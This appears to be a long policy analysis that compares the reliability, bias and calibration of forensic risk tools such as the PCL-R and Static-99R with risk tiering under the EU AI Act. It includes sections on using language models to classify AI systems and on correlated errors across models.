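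The compliance study by Marino and colleagues offers a better comparison between models and people. It compared ten models' ratings of each document with the median expert rating. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts' alpha was 0.65, but this does not mean that the best model was more reliable than they were, because a median of three ratings smooths out differences in how strict individual experts are. The models also had biases. For example, o3 mini rated 54% of the documents as more compliant than the median expert did, and under 2% as less compliant.

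### Could models make tiering consistent?

The strongest evidence for using models comes from a different task, labelling conversations by category. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave panels of models a detailed written definition of each category, and disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to rely on intuition and to pick one label when several applied. Assessors who pick only one label would also misapply the AI Act, because its categories overlap. Most of the remaining disagreements between models arose where the definitions were ambiguous, so a regulator could use such disagreements to find rules that need clarification.

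Providers that all use the same model can agree on a tier and still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 providers sell the same kind of product, and each independently has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong tier. About 200 will get it wrong, and an authority can see that they disagree. If they all accept one answer from a model that has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that they all choose the wrong tier and an 80% chance that none do. The expected number of errors is still 200, but there is no disagreement to alert the authority.

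The same model may give different providers different answers. Virgolin and colleagues repeated their questions after a longer conversation in which a simulated user suggested the first answer might be wrong. The share of fully correct answers from gpt-5.5 with web search fell from 89% to 85%, although the version with the look-up tool held steady. A provider who wants a low tier could also reword the product description until the model assigned one. An authority would need to use the same model, prompt and documents for every provider, and ideally write the product descriptions itself.

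Using several models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong about 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models / [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation]

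The votes of the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent opinions because the models' errors are correlated. If the errors of the appliedAI Institute's five models were equally correlated, their votes would be equivalent to about two independent opinions. The correlation for AI Act tiers could be higher or lower, since the nine-model panel did a different task.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common when both models are accurate. An authority that relies on disagreement between models to find mistakes may therefore catch a smaller share of them as models improve, even though better models make fewer mistakes overall.

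Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If both have the same error rate, it simplifies to:

shared errors = error rate² + correlation × error rate × (1 − error rate)

If two models each wrongly clear 10% of high-risk systems and their errors are independent, they will both clear the same 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, they will both clear 3.25%. The second model still catches about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes, but more than three times as many high-risk systems get past both models as would if their errors were independent.

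Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

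Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no reference labels. An authority could ask each model separately whether a system is high-risk and whether it is not high-risk. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if two models do so, they share an error. The check cannot detect models that consistently give the same wrong tier, so a lawyer who has not seen the models' answers still needs to classify some of the systems. Those should include systems that every model placed in the same tier, particularly a low one.

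## Agreement on forensic risk tools in research and in practice

Raters using forensic risk tools agree most when they are trained, have nothing at stake, and score the same file. Agreement between evaluators doing their ordinary work, known as field reliability, is usually lower. Providers and authorities will also assign AI tiers as part of their ordinary work, so the causes of the lower agreement matter more here than the highest reliability coefficients.

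### Research conditions

In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2024) asked 163 staff at psychiatric units and child protection institutions in Norway and Sweden to assess three written cases of about a page each. The staff used V-RISK-Y, a 12-item checklist for violence risk in people aged 12 to 18. The rater answers each item and then chooses low, moderate or high risk by judgment. The staff had no training in scoring and typically spent 15 to 30 minutes on the three cases together.

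The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for the total score and 0.97 for the risk level. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the statistical model behind it did not converge (the software never reached a stable estimate) and because the cases were easy to tell apart. Most staff rated two of them high and the third low.

The published counts imply that two staff members picked at random would give the same case the same level about 76% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.58 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.83 if the levels are treated as evenly spaced. The lower figure is probably the better guide for legal tiers, because their duties do not rise in even steps.

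Agreement on single items ranged from 0.94 for past or current violence to 0.01 for severe symptoms of mental disorder. On the symptoms item, staff gave a similar spread of answers for each case. For the first case, 10 answered "no", 19 "don't know", 62 "maybe" and 68 "yes". The cases mentioned no diagnoses, so staff had to infer one from a page of description. They still mostly chose the same overall level, so assessors can agree on a category without agreeing on the reasons for it.

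In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), two researchers at a Dutch forensic institute had more preparation and much longer files. They took a two-day course in the VERA-2R, a structured professional judgment tool for extremist violence, then independently assessed 30 people with terrorism convictions using court, police and probation records. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.79 for the tool's 34 main indicators. It was 0.81 for the final judgment of low, moderate or high risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.91.

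Some of this agreement came from the study's design. Duits and Kempes told the second researcher which sources the first had used, so that the two researchers would not rely on contradictory reports. They also scored an indicator as low when the file contained nothing about it. Both choices prevented disagreements that would arise in practice.

One researcher also assessed 33 cases twice, at least six months apart, and the results help explain why some indicators failed. For "motivated by excitement and adventure", the correlation was 0.59 between the two researchers and only 0.50 between one researcher's first and second ratings. The wording was apparently too vague for even one person to apply consistently. For "change in concept of the enemy", the correlation was 0.31 between researchers but 0.87 for the same researcher, who evidently interpreted the indicator consistently but differently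 from the other. Duits and Kempes suspect that the instructions do not make clear how to score someone who has no enemy.

An extra rule could settle the second kind of disagreement, but the first may need a different question. For example, Duits and Kempes suggest replacing another unreliable indicator, "problems with school and work", with school dropout and dismissal from work. A study of AI tiers could use the same method by giving assessors some of their earlier files again after a few months.

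### Working evaluators

The most closely studied tool in the field is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). An evaluator scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2. Some items are traits, such as superficial charm or lack of remorse, and others are behaviours, such as juvenile delinquency. The conventional cut-off for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. US courts often see PCL-R scores alongside Static-99 or Static-99R scores in civil commitment cases, where a state tries to confine a sexual offender after their prison sentence ends.

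The PCL-R manual reports an intraclass correlation of 0.89 for the total score, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Reviews cited in *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* put the Static-99R between 0.84 and 0.95. Field results vary much more. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009) compared scores from experts on opposing sides of commitment cases. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, 2012) studied Florida evaluators hired by a state agency. *Implications of Static-99 Field Reliability Findings for Score Use and Reporting* (Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues, 2012) used routine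 correctional assessments from Texas and New Jersey. *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2016) compared scores that 178 sexual offenders in Ontario received at a prison intake unit and later at a treatment centre.

| Evaluators | PCL-R | Static-99 or Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or research reviews | 0.89 | 0.84–0.95 |
| Opposing experts (Meeks and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.64 |
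| Agency evaluators, Florida (Miller and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Routine assessments, Texas and New Jersey (Boccaccini and colleagues) | – | 0.79 and 0.88 |
| Prison and hospital raters, Belgium (Palo Alto University) | 0.42 | – |
| Prison and treatment centre, Ontario (Ismail and Looman) | 0.90 | – |

Evaluators often disagree about individuals even when reliability coefficients are relatively high. In Texas and New Jersey, pairs of evaluators gave different Static-99 totals to about 45% of offenders, and Boccaccini and colleagues note that a one-point difference can affect the decision. In *California Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Evaluations in the Field* (2021), evaluators' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

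Agreement also tends to be worst among high scorers, whose liberty is most likely to depend on the result. Rice, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?*, examined 21,983 offenders. Among those who first scored 6, only about 40% had the same score at their most recent assessment. In Ontario, the PCL-R correlation was 0.90 for the full sample but 0.63 for men who had first scored 25 or more. Much of that difference comes from the narrower range of scores, which alone would lower the correlation to a little over 0.7 if scores followed a bell curve. The rest may be due to chance or to a real difficulty with high scorers.

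### What lowers agreement in the field

Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, since the Belgian raters were not on opposing sides. Ismail and Looman also cite a 2015 study of Canadian cases in which PCL-R agreement was poor even between experts on the same side.

Some evaluators score more strictly than others. In a Texas study of 558 offenders and 14 evaluators, summarised by Palo Alto University, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in PCL-R totals. Ismail and Looman describe a smaller Texas study that tried to separate individual scoring habits from the effect of which side had hired the expert. It attributed 28% of the variation in scores to the hiring side, and 34% of the differences between raters to those habits.

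Evaluators agree less on items that require more interpretation. In Ontario, the correlation was 0.78 for the PCL-R's interpersonal and emotional traits and 0.90 for its behavioural items. The least reliable item was pathological lying, and the most reliable was criminal versatility, which an evaluator can score largely from a criminal record.

Evaluators' training also varies. Researchers can retrain or replace raters who score unreliably, but a court has to work with the expert it gets. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* reports that the Texas researchers found less evidence of differences between evaluators when they looked only at the 11 who had attended a workshop. This is weak evidence that training helps, because the three others may have differed in other ways and differences are harder to detect in a smaller group. Evaluators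 in practice also work under time pressure and with records of varying quality, so two of them may score the same person on different evidence.

Assessors in the field can reach good agreement, as they did in Ontario. The same firm trained the assessors at both sites. They interviewed each offender and read the file, followed the manual's item descriptions, and usually discussed the scoring with a colleague who knew the offender. Neither site was working for one side of a court case. Even so, two scores for the same man differed by as much as 15 points.

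### Experts who thought they had a side

Court records can't show whether experts shift their scores to suit a client, because lawyers may choose experts who already favor their side. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by deceiving its participants. The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on the PCL-R and Static-99R in return for scoring some files a few weeks later. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

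The researchers randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Each expert spent about 15 minutes with a supposed attorney for that side. The defence attorney stressed that not every sex offender poses a high risk, while the prosecution attorney stressed that these particular offenders were more likely than others to reoffend. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that the attorneys hinted at more paid work. The experts earned $400 and scored up to four real cases, using the same files on both sides. The researchers discarded the data from four experts who guessed that they were being deceived.

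*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports the effect sizes as d, the difference between the two sides' average scores in standard deviations. Short counts 99 experts, presumably those left after all exclusions.

| Tool | Effect size (d) | Chance that a prosecution expert scores higher than a defence expert |
|---|---|---|
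| PCL-R, significant differences | 0.55–0.85 | 65–73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14–0.42 | 54–62% |

The percentages in the last column assume that scores follow a bell curve, and they would be 50% if the side made no difference. Short describes the Static-99R differences as not statistically significant, but *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports a significant difference in one of the four cases. Either way, the evidence of bias is much stronger for the PCL-R.

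The likely reason is that the PCL-R leaves more to judgment. An expert who suspects that a man is dangerous can read superficial charm into an ambiguous interview, but cannot easily count a conviction that isn't in the record. Fixed scoring rules may just move the bias to a later step, though. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts that suggests partisanship affects how they report and interpret Static-99R scores.

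On the three main cases, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts. Pacific Standard reports that if one paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score would be more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Normal variation should have produced fewer than 3%. But partisanship probably explains only about half of that 29%. An average gap of three points and a d of about 0.7 imply a standard deviation of roughly 4.3 points among experts on the same side. With that much variation and no partisanship, the prosecution's score would still be more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs.

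The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's scores shifted. It probably understates the effect in real cases, where experts spend longer with the lawyers and may receive different documents. Short cites a study of 23 Texas trials in which the gap on the PCL-R was larger (d = 1.03), although that figure also includes any effect of lawyers choosing sympathetic experts.

Most experts do not think partisan bias affects them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that participants knew about this bias in general but often overlooked it in themselves. Reminding people of their duty may not help much. Short gave some participants a summary of an expert witness's duties and found no reduction in bias, though with only 38 participants the study could have missed a moderate one.

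### When the answer is "don't know"

V-RISK-Y lets evaluators answer "don't know" when they can't find a fact. Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, examined what happened after staff used this option. They followed 517 young people in psychiatric units and residential care, of whom 59 were violent or made threats during their stay. Staff had answered "don't know" for 15.5% to 43.3% of the young people, depending on the item.

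On 11 of the 12 items, violence was more common after "don't know" than after "no". The gap was widest for poor insight, where violence followed 16.0% of "don't know" answers and 4.8% of "no" answers. For lack of empathy, the rates were 17.4% and 6.5%. Sex and type of institution explained part of the difference. Once Laake and colleagues controlled for both, only lack of empathy remained significant, with odds of violence about 2.1 times as high after "don't know" (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.12). This is weak evidence, because 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result even if violence were equally common after both answers.

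Still, nothing here supports the common practice of treating missing information as a "no". Duits and Kempes scored the terrorism files this way, assuming that the records would mention an indicator if it were present. The rule helps two raters agree, because both give missing information the same low score, but that score could be wrong.

Missing facts are common in AI classification too, as with the appliedAI Institute's 69 unclear startups. A form for AI systems should therefore keep "unknown" separate from "no" at each step. Counting an unknown as a "no" would give providers a reason not to look for the missing fact, while counting it towards the higher tier until someone supplied the fact would give them a reason to find out.

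### Providers as their own assessors

A provider that classifies its own product has a conflict of interest like that of an expert hired by one side in a trial, and in some ways a worse one. The experts in the experiment were offered $400 and a hint of future work, while a provider may save a large part of its compliance budget by staying out of the high tier. In a trial, the other side can also hire an expert, and a difference between the two scores at least alerts the court to a problem. Nobody routinely produces a second classification of an AI system, so bias in the first may go unnoticed.

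Other differences favour the provider. It could be fined for classifying a system too low, whereas the experts in the experiment faced no penalty for a skewed score. It also knows its system far better than an evaluator can know a defendant after an interview and a few hours with the file. This should reduce errors from missing facts, but it also makes bias harder to detect, because an authority depends on the provider for much of its information about the system.

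Assigning an AI system to a tier depends more on interpreting the law than on rating traits, and some steps leave more room for bias than others. Deciding whether a product is a toy, or whether software grades university students, is closer to counting convictions than to judging remorse. Judging remorse is a better comparison for deciding whether a rota tool makes a "significant" change to someone's hours, or whether a system that matches a listed use poses no significant risk. If the forensic results carry over, self-interest should affect answers to these vaguer questions most. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment with similar implications. Despite its title, it suggests that partisanship may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, because experts then have more room to disagree.

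A small bias in scoring can move many cases across a cut-off. The Ontario offenders averaged about 24 on the PCL-R at intake, with a standard deviation of about 7. If their scores were normally distributed, roughly 22% would score 30 or more. If every evaluator scored three points lower, which was the gap between the two sides in the experiment, only about 12% would. No one knows whether AI providers' assessments are biased by a comparable amount.

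Researchers could test this with the same design by giving compliance lawyers one borderline file, telling half that the provider had hired them and half that an authority had, and comparing the tiers they chose. If 50% of the authority's lawyers and 30% of the provider's chose the high tier, about 93 lawyers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding a neutral group would show which group's choices had shifted.

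### Remedies from forensic practice

Precise scoring rules reduce both honest disagreement and opportunities for bias, but they can leave out relevant information. Palo Alto University describes a study in which graduate students scored the PCL-R from files, while licensed clinicians also interviewed the person. The students' scores varied less, but the clinicians' scores better predicted later violence. Similarly, if an authority replaced "significant risk" with a count of users, assessors might agree more often but sort systems into tiers less accurately.

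Training works best when it ends with a test. Authorities could ask their own staff and outside reviewers to classify a set of files with settled answers, and retrain those who fall short, as researchers do with their raters. This would help prevent misreadings of terms such as "safety component", but would do less to counter self-interest, which affected the experts in the experiment even though they had just had two days of training.

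Adding a second rater offers more protection. *Out of their minds* reports that in Switzerland, two experts usually interview the same defendant separately. In the Florida study, the PCL-R's reliability rose from 0.60 for one evaluator's score to 0.75 for the average of two. But averaging reduces only the errors that the two raters don't share, so a second opinion from a consultant paid by the provider might add little. Legal tiers can't be averaged, so a scheme would also need a rule for resolving disagreements. In the California study, two more independent experts assessed each person on whom the first evaluators had disagreed.

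Evaluators can also report how uncertain a score is. The usual measure is:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 7.4 points, a PCL-R score of 24 has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way if reliability is 0.90, and about 9 points if it is 0.60. Only the wider range includes the cut-off of 30. An evaluator who uses the higher reliability in the manual may therefore give a court too much confidence in the score. Most AI tiers have no score, but a provider could state which classification step it was least sure of and which tier would apply if that answer were different. An authority could then check the systems with reported doubts first, provided it also checked some of those without.

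Palo Alto University also recommends that evaluators finish scoring before they learn who hired them, and compare their average scores for the two sides over time. A provider can't be blind to its own interest, but an outside reviewer could be if the authority chose the reviewer, collected the fee from the provider and withheld the provider's preferred tier until the reviewer had chosen one.

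## Follow-up studies of forensic tools: prediction and calibration drift

Evaluators can agree perfectly about who is dangerous and still be wrong, so researchers test a forensic tool's predictive validity by scoring a group of people, waiting, and recording who reoffends. To save time, many researchers instead have raters score old case files without knowing what happened next, then look up each person's later criminal record.

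The usual summary of the results is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people (discrimination), but not whether, for example, 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% reoffend (calibration).

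### How well the tools predict

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering nine common tools and 24,847 people. Of these people, 23.7% offended over an average of about four years. Tools that predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72, which means that such a tool would rank a person who later offended above one who did not about 72% of the time. Fazel and colleagues note that scores for predicting heart disease do about as well, but that a false alarm about violence can keep a person locked up.

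Later reviews cover other tools and settings. *The key role of base rates* (2025) examines four well-established tools. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) examines one actuarial tool for assessing the risk of violence. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart, 2025) summarises a review of tools that police officers use.

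| Review | Studies or samples | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazel and colleagues | 73 | 24,847 | 0.66–0.74, by type of offence |
| *The key role of base rates* | 96 | Not given | 0.68–0.71, by tool |
| Ogonah and colleagues | 50 | 10,460 | 0.64–0.72 for violence, by tool |
| Au and colleagues | 15 | 3,932 | 0.72 for violence, 0.65 for sexual offences |
| Burghart | 29 | 256,125 | 0.67 |

The results are consistent but modest, and they do not hold in every setting. The VRAG-R did not predict violence inside hospitals in either of the two studies that tested this.

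Tools also do better than unaided judgment, though until recently the evidence for this was poor. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021) found that, in the reviews it examined, two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had serious flaws. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) therefore included only studies that compared the two directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for study quality.

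Experts disagree about how much structure a tool needs. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, recommends actuarial tools because fixed rules make both scores and accuracy vary less between evaluators. Fazel and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured professional judgment. This disagreement is relevant to whether an AI scheme should resemble Canada's questionnaire or the EU's written criteria. However, the evidence for actuarial tools may not apply to Canada's questionnaire, because nobody chose its questions for their record of predicting harm.

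### Why low-risk labels are right more often

In the violence studies, 91% of the people labelled low-risk committed no recorded violence (the negative predictive value), but only 41% of those labelled moderate or high risk became violent. The difference is partly due to the base rate. The median share of people who became violent was 32%, so labels assigned at random would have been right for about 68% of the people marked low-risk and 32% of the others. The tools improved on these figures by 23 and 9 percentage points.

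The cut-off explains the rest. Fazel and colleagues counted moderate risk together with high risk, which gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of only 36%. In a typical group of 100 people, 32 would become violent. The moderate-or-high group would include about 29 of them, along with 44 people who would not become violent. Evaluators gave the low-risk label sparingly, so it was fairly dependable. Only 27 people would receive it, and 3 of them would become violent.

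A stricter cut-off puts more people in the low-risk group. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* followed 100 people in Sweden for five years after sexual offences. Its percentages imply that 8 of the 31 people who scored 6 or more reoffended, as did 3 of the 69 who scored lower. Among those labelled low-risk, 96% did not reoffend, compared with 89% of the whole group.

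When an offence is very rare, almost any tool's low-risk label looks accurate. *The key role of base rates* estimated negative predictive values of about 99% for sexual offences, with positive predictive values between 3% and 13%. Similarly, if very few AI systems outside the high tier caused harm, that alone would be weak evidence that the tiers are valid, because serious harm may be rare in every tier.

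### One label, many rates

The rate of reoffending that corresponds to a "high risk" label varies widely between samples. In a quarter of the samples for tools that predict violence, 27% or fewer of the people labelled moderate or high risk became violent, and in another quarter 60% or more did. For tools that predict sexual offences, the median share of people with these labels who went on to commit one was 23%.

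Even two closely related tools can attach the same words to different reoffending rates. The Static-99R and Static-2002R serve the same purpose, and largely the same team developed both. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists five risk levels for both. A man who scores 4 on each tool is at "above average risk" on the Static-99R, with a predicted five-year reoffending rate of 9.2%, but at "average risk" on the Static-2002R, with a slightly higher predicted rate of 9.7%. One reason for the mismatch may be that the team updated the Static-99R's rates in 2021 but left the Static-2002R's five-year rates unchanged.

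This man also ranks at about the 80th percentile on one tool and the 64th on the other. Babchishin, Hanson and Helmus (2011), in *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction*, compared three such tools on 20 samples with about 7,500 people. Each tool improved the prediction when added to the others, so the three cannot all rank people in the same order. They also note that it is unclear what evaluators should do when the results differ. Helmus generally favours averaging, except when one tool suits the person badly, for example when a man is over 60 and the tool takes little account of age.

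### How the Static-99R's rates came loose from its scores

The Static-99R corrects an earlier tool, the Static-99, by giving age more weight. Helmus, Thornton and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*, explain that developers usually build such tools on samples with an average age well under 50. Because crime declines with age, the Static-99 overestimated reoffending among older men.

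*Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (2012) combined 23 samples with 8,106 people. Men with higher scores consistently reoffended more often than men with lower scores, and by a similar margin across samples, but the reoffending rate at any given score varied widely between samples. A score of 5 therefore reliably indicated more risk than a score of 2, though the actual level of risk at either score was uncertain.

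Some of this variation looks like change over time, and some comes from differences between populations. The term "calibration drift" covers both, and the Static-99R studies do not cleanly separate them. Helmus cites a 1998 analysis in which 13% of men with sexual offences reoffended sexually within four to five years. The five-year rate is closer to 7% in 12 more representative samples, and was 4% in a recent study of over 17,000 men in Texas. But the older figure is also high because researchers tended to study dangerous groups, such as men in intensive treatment programmes. Helmus and Thornton add that men with the same score can differ in psychological risk factors that the tool leaves out, so a sample with more of these factors will have a higher reoffending rate at every score.

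The developers responded by revising the norms, the tables that convert scores into expected sexual recidivism rates. Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016) published one set in *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?*, and the 2021 workbook updated part of it. Evaluators now have one table for routine samples and another for men whom authorities had already selected as high-risk. A score of 5 corresponds to an expected five-year recidivism rate of 12.8% in the first table and 21.2% in the second.

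Having two tables makes each more accurate for its own population, but an evaluator who wants to please one side could choose the table that favors it. The right choice is also not always obvious. In the Swedish study, the routine table fitted much better even though everyone in the sample had a mental disorder. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* found that the high-risk table overestimated reoffending after 5 and 10 years but was close to the observed rates after 15 and 20 years.

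### Recalibrating a score

Statisticians repair calibration using log-odds. The odds of reoffending are the probability of reoffending divided by the probability of not reoffending, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Lee and Hanson, whose 2021 study *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences* summarises, describe the Static-99R's norms as a straight line on this scale:

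log-odds = intercept + slope × (score − 2)

The intercept sets the rate for a man with the median score of 2, and the slope measures how sharply risk rises with each point. The workbook's five-year rates for routine samples correspond to an intercept of about −3.03 and a slope of about 0.37. The rate is therefore 4.6% at a score of 2, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 1.45.

Suppose that 10,000 men have the same mix of scores as the Canadian men behind the workbook's percentiles. The routine norms predict that about 6.5% of them will reoffend within five years, but reoffending falls and only 4% do. The norms predict that 95 of the 740 men who score 5 will reoffend. If the log-odds of reoffending have fallen by the same amount at every score, only 59 of them will.

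To recalibrate the tool, a statistician lowers the intercept until the predicted total matches the observed one, which here means subtracting 0.53 from everyone's log-odds. For a score of 5, the log-odds fall from −1.92 to −2.45, and the predicted rate falls from 12.8% to 7.9%. No one's rank changes, so a prison that offers treatment to the highest scorers would treat the same men. But an evaluator who still told a court that a man with a score of 5 had a 12.8% risk would overstate it by about 60%.

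Sometimes the slope needs to change too. The general correction is:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In the example, a is −0.53 and b is 1. For the two Static-99R tables, b is below 1 because each point raises the odds less in the high-risk table, by a factor of about 1.28, than in the routine norms. Raising the intercept of the routine norms to match the high-risk table at a score of 2 would give a rate of 28% at a score of 5, well above the table's 21.2%. With a at −0.03 and b at 0.67, the formula matches the table at both scores.

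Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) provide a second case in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*. They tested the VRAG-R on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The tool ranked them well by risk over five and ten years but substantially overestimated how many would be violent. Its developers had built the original version on men at a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, so differences between the populations are at least as likely to explain the overestimate as change over time.

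Such problems may be common, since researchers seldom look for them. Only 1 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration. Au and colleagues planned to pool calibration results for the VRAG-R but found too few.

Recalibration also needs enough cases of harm. Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen*, followed 858 people released from Norwegian prisons for an average of six years, and 29 of them (3.4%) committed a new sexual offence. With so few reoffenders, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 4.8%. A new intercept based on this sample would be imprecise, and new rates for individual scores would be little better than guesses.

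### Two objections to the follow-up studies

Developers often evaluate their own tools. In the review of police tools that Burghart summarises, studies led by developers reported notably better results than independent ones. One way to avoid this bias is to use only independent tests, as Ogonah and colleagues did in their main analysis. They found an AUC of 0.69 for the VRAG, the predecessor of the VRAG-R. Au and colleagues report an average of 0.72 across more than 60 replications. The difference is small and could be due to chance, so for this tool at least, developer bias does not account for the predictive validity. Developers also publish unfavourable results, and some of the Static-99R's developers helped to document its unstable rates.

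A more serious objection is that 47 of the 50 studies of discharged patients measured reoffending by official records, such as charges and convictions, which miss unreported and unsolved crimes. If the police miss the same share of offences at every score, the tool will still rank people fairly well, and only the recorded reoffending rates will be too low. But if the police watch people with high scores more closely, the tool will look more accurate than it is.

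Detection would have to be very uneven to produce the tools' usual AUCs by itself. If evaluators label half of a group high-risk at random, 20% of each half will reoffend when the group's overall rate is 20%. If the police then catch 60% of the reoffenders labelled high-risk but only 30% of the others, the random labels will have an AUC of 0.59. To reach 0.72, the police would have to catch the high-risk reoffenders about eight times as often as the others. Biased records could therefore inflate the AUCs, but they are unlikely to account for all of the tools' apparent success.

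Neither reply shows that using a tool reduces crime. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* mentions only one randomised trial, in which some outpatient services added a structured tool to their routine assessments. Overall crime was no different in those services, and violent crime was worse. A tool can identify the right people even when no one knows how to help them. Similarly, a tiering scheme could identify the right AI systems even if the duties attached to its tiers don't reduce harm.

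### What drift would mean for AI tiers

AI risk tiers could lose their calibration, as forensic tools do. Hiring software might become less discriminatory through better testing, or more discriminatory through a new kind of model, while its tier stayed the same. Nobody could show that the tier's calibration had drifted, because none of the schemes gives an expected rate of harm. The Static-99R's high-risk table gave expected rates, and without them researchers could not have discovered that it overestimated reoffending after five years.

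A regulator could publish expected rates too. If it predicted that 1% of high-risk hiring systems would cause a serious incident each year, and the true rate had fallen to 0.5%, it would need to follow about 2,600 systems for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Few Annex III categories are likely to have that many systems in any one country, so authorities would have to pool their records. Canada's scheme would be the easiest to calibrate because every project already has a score to compare with later complaints or errors.

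Follow-up studies suggest that forensic tools' risk rankings stay accurate longer than their predicted rates. This would favor tiers, which are mostly rankings, but it may not carry over to AI. An earlier conviction probably means much the same in Texas as in Ontario, whereas the products behind a listed AI use can change completely in a few years. New uses also appear, and any that are not on the list start outside the high tier, however dangerous they are.

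### How the EU can revise its high-risk list

Article 7 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to amend Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, by delegated act, without new legislation. The Commission can add or modify a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as those already listed. In assessing that risk, the Commission considers criteria including the system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes, and the harm it has caused or could cause. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

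*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of high-risk uses and the list of prohibited practices need amendment. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether to extend existing areas of high-risk use or add new ones. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, but the article does not require an estimate of the expected rate of harm.

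The European Commission published the first annual review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. The report drew on discussions with member states, 547 replies to a public consultation, and 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles mostly from news reports.

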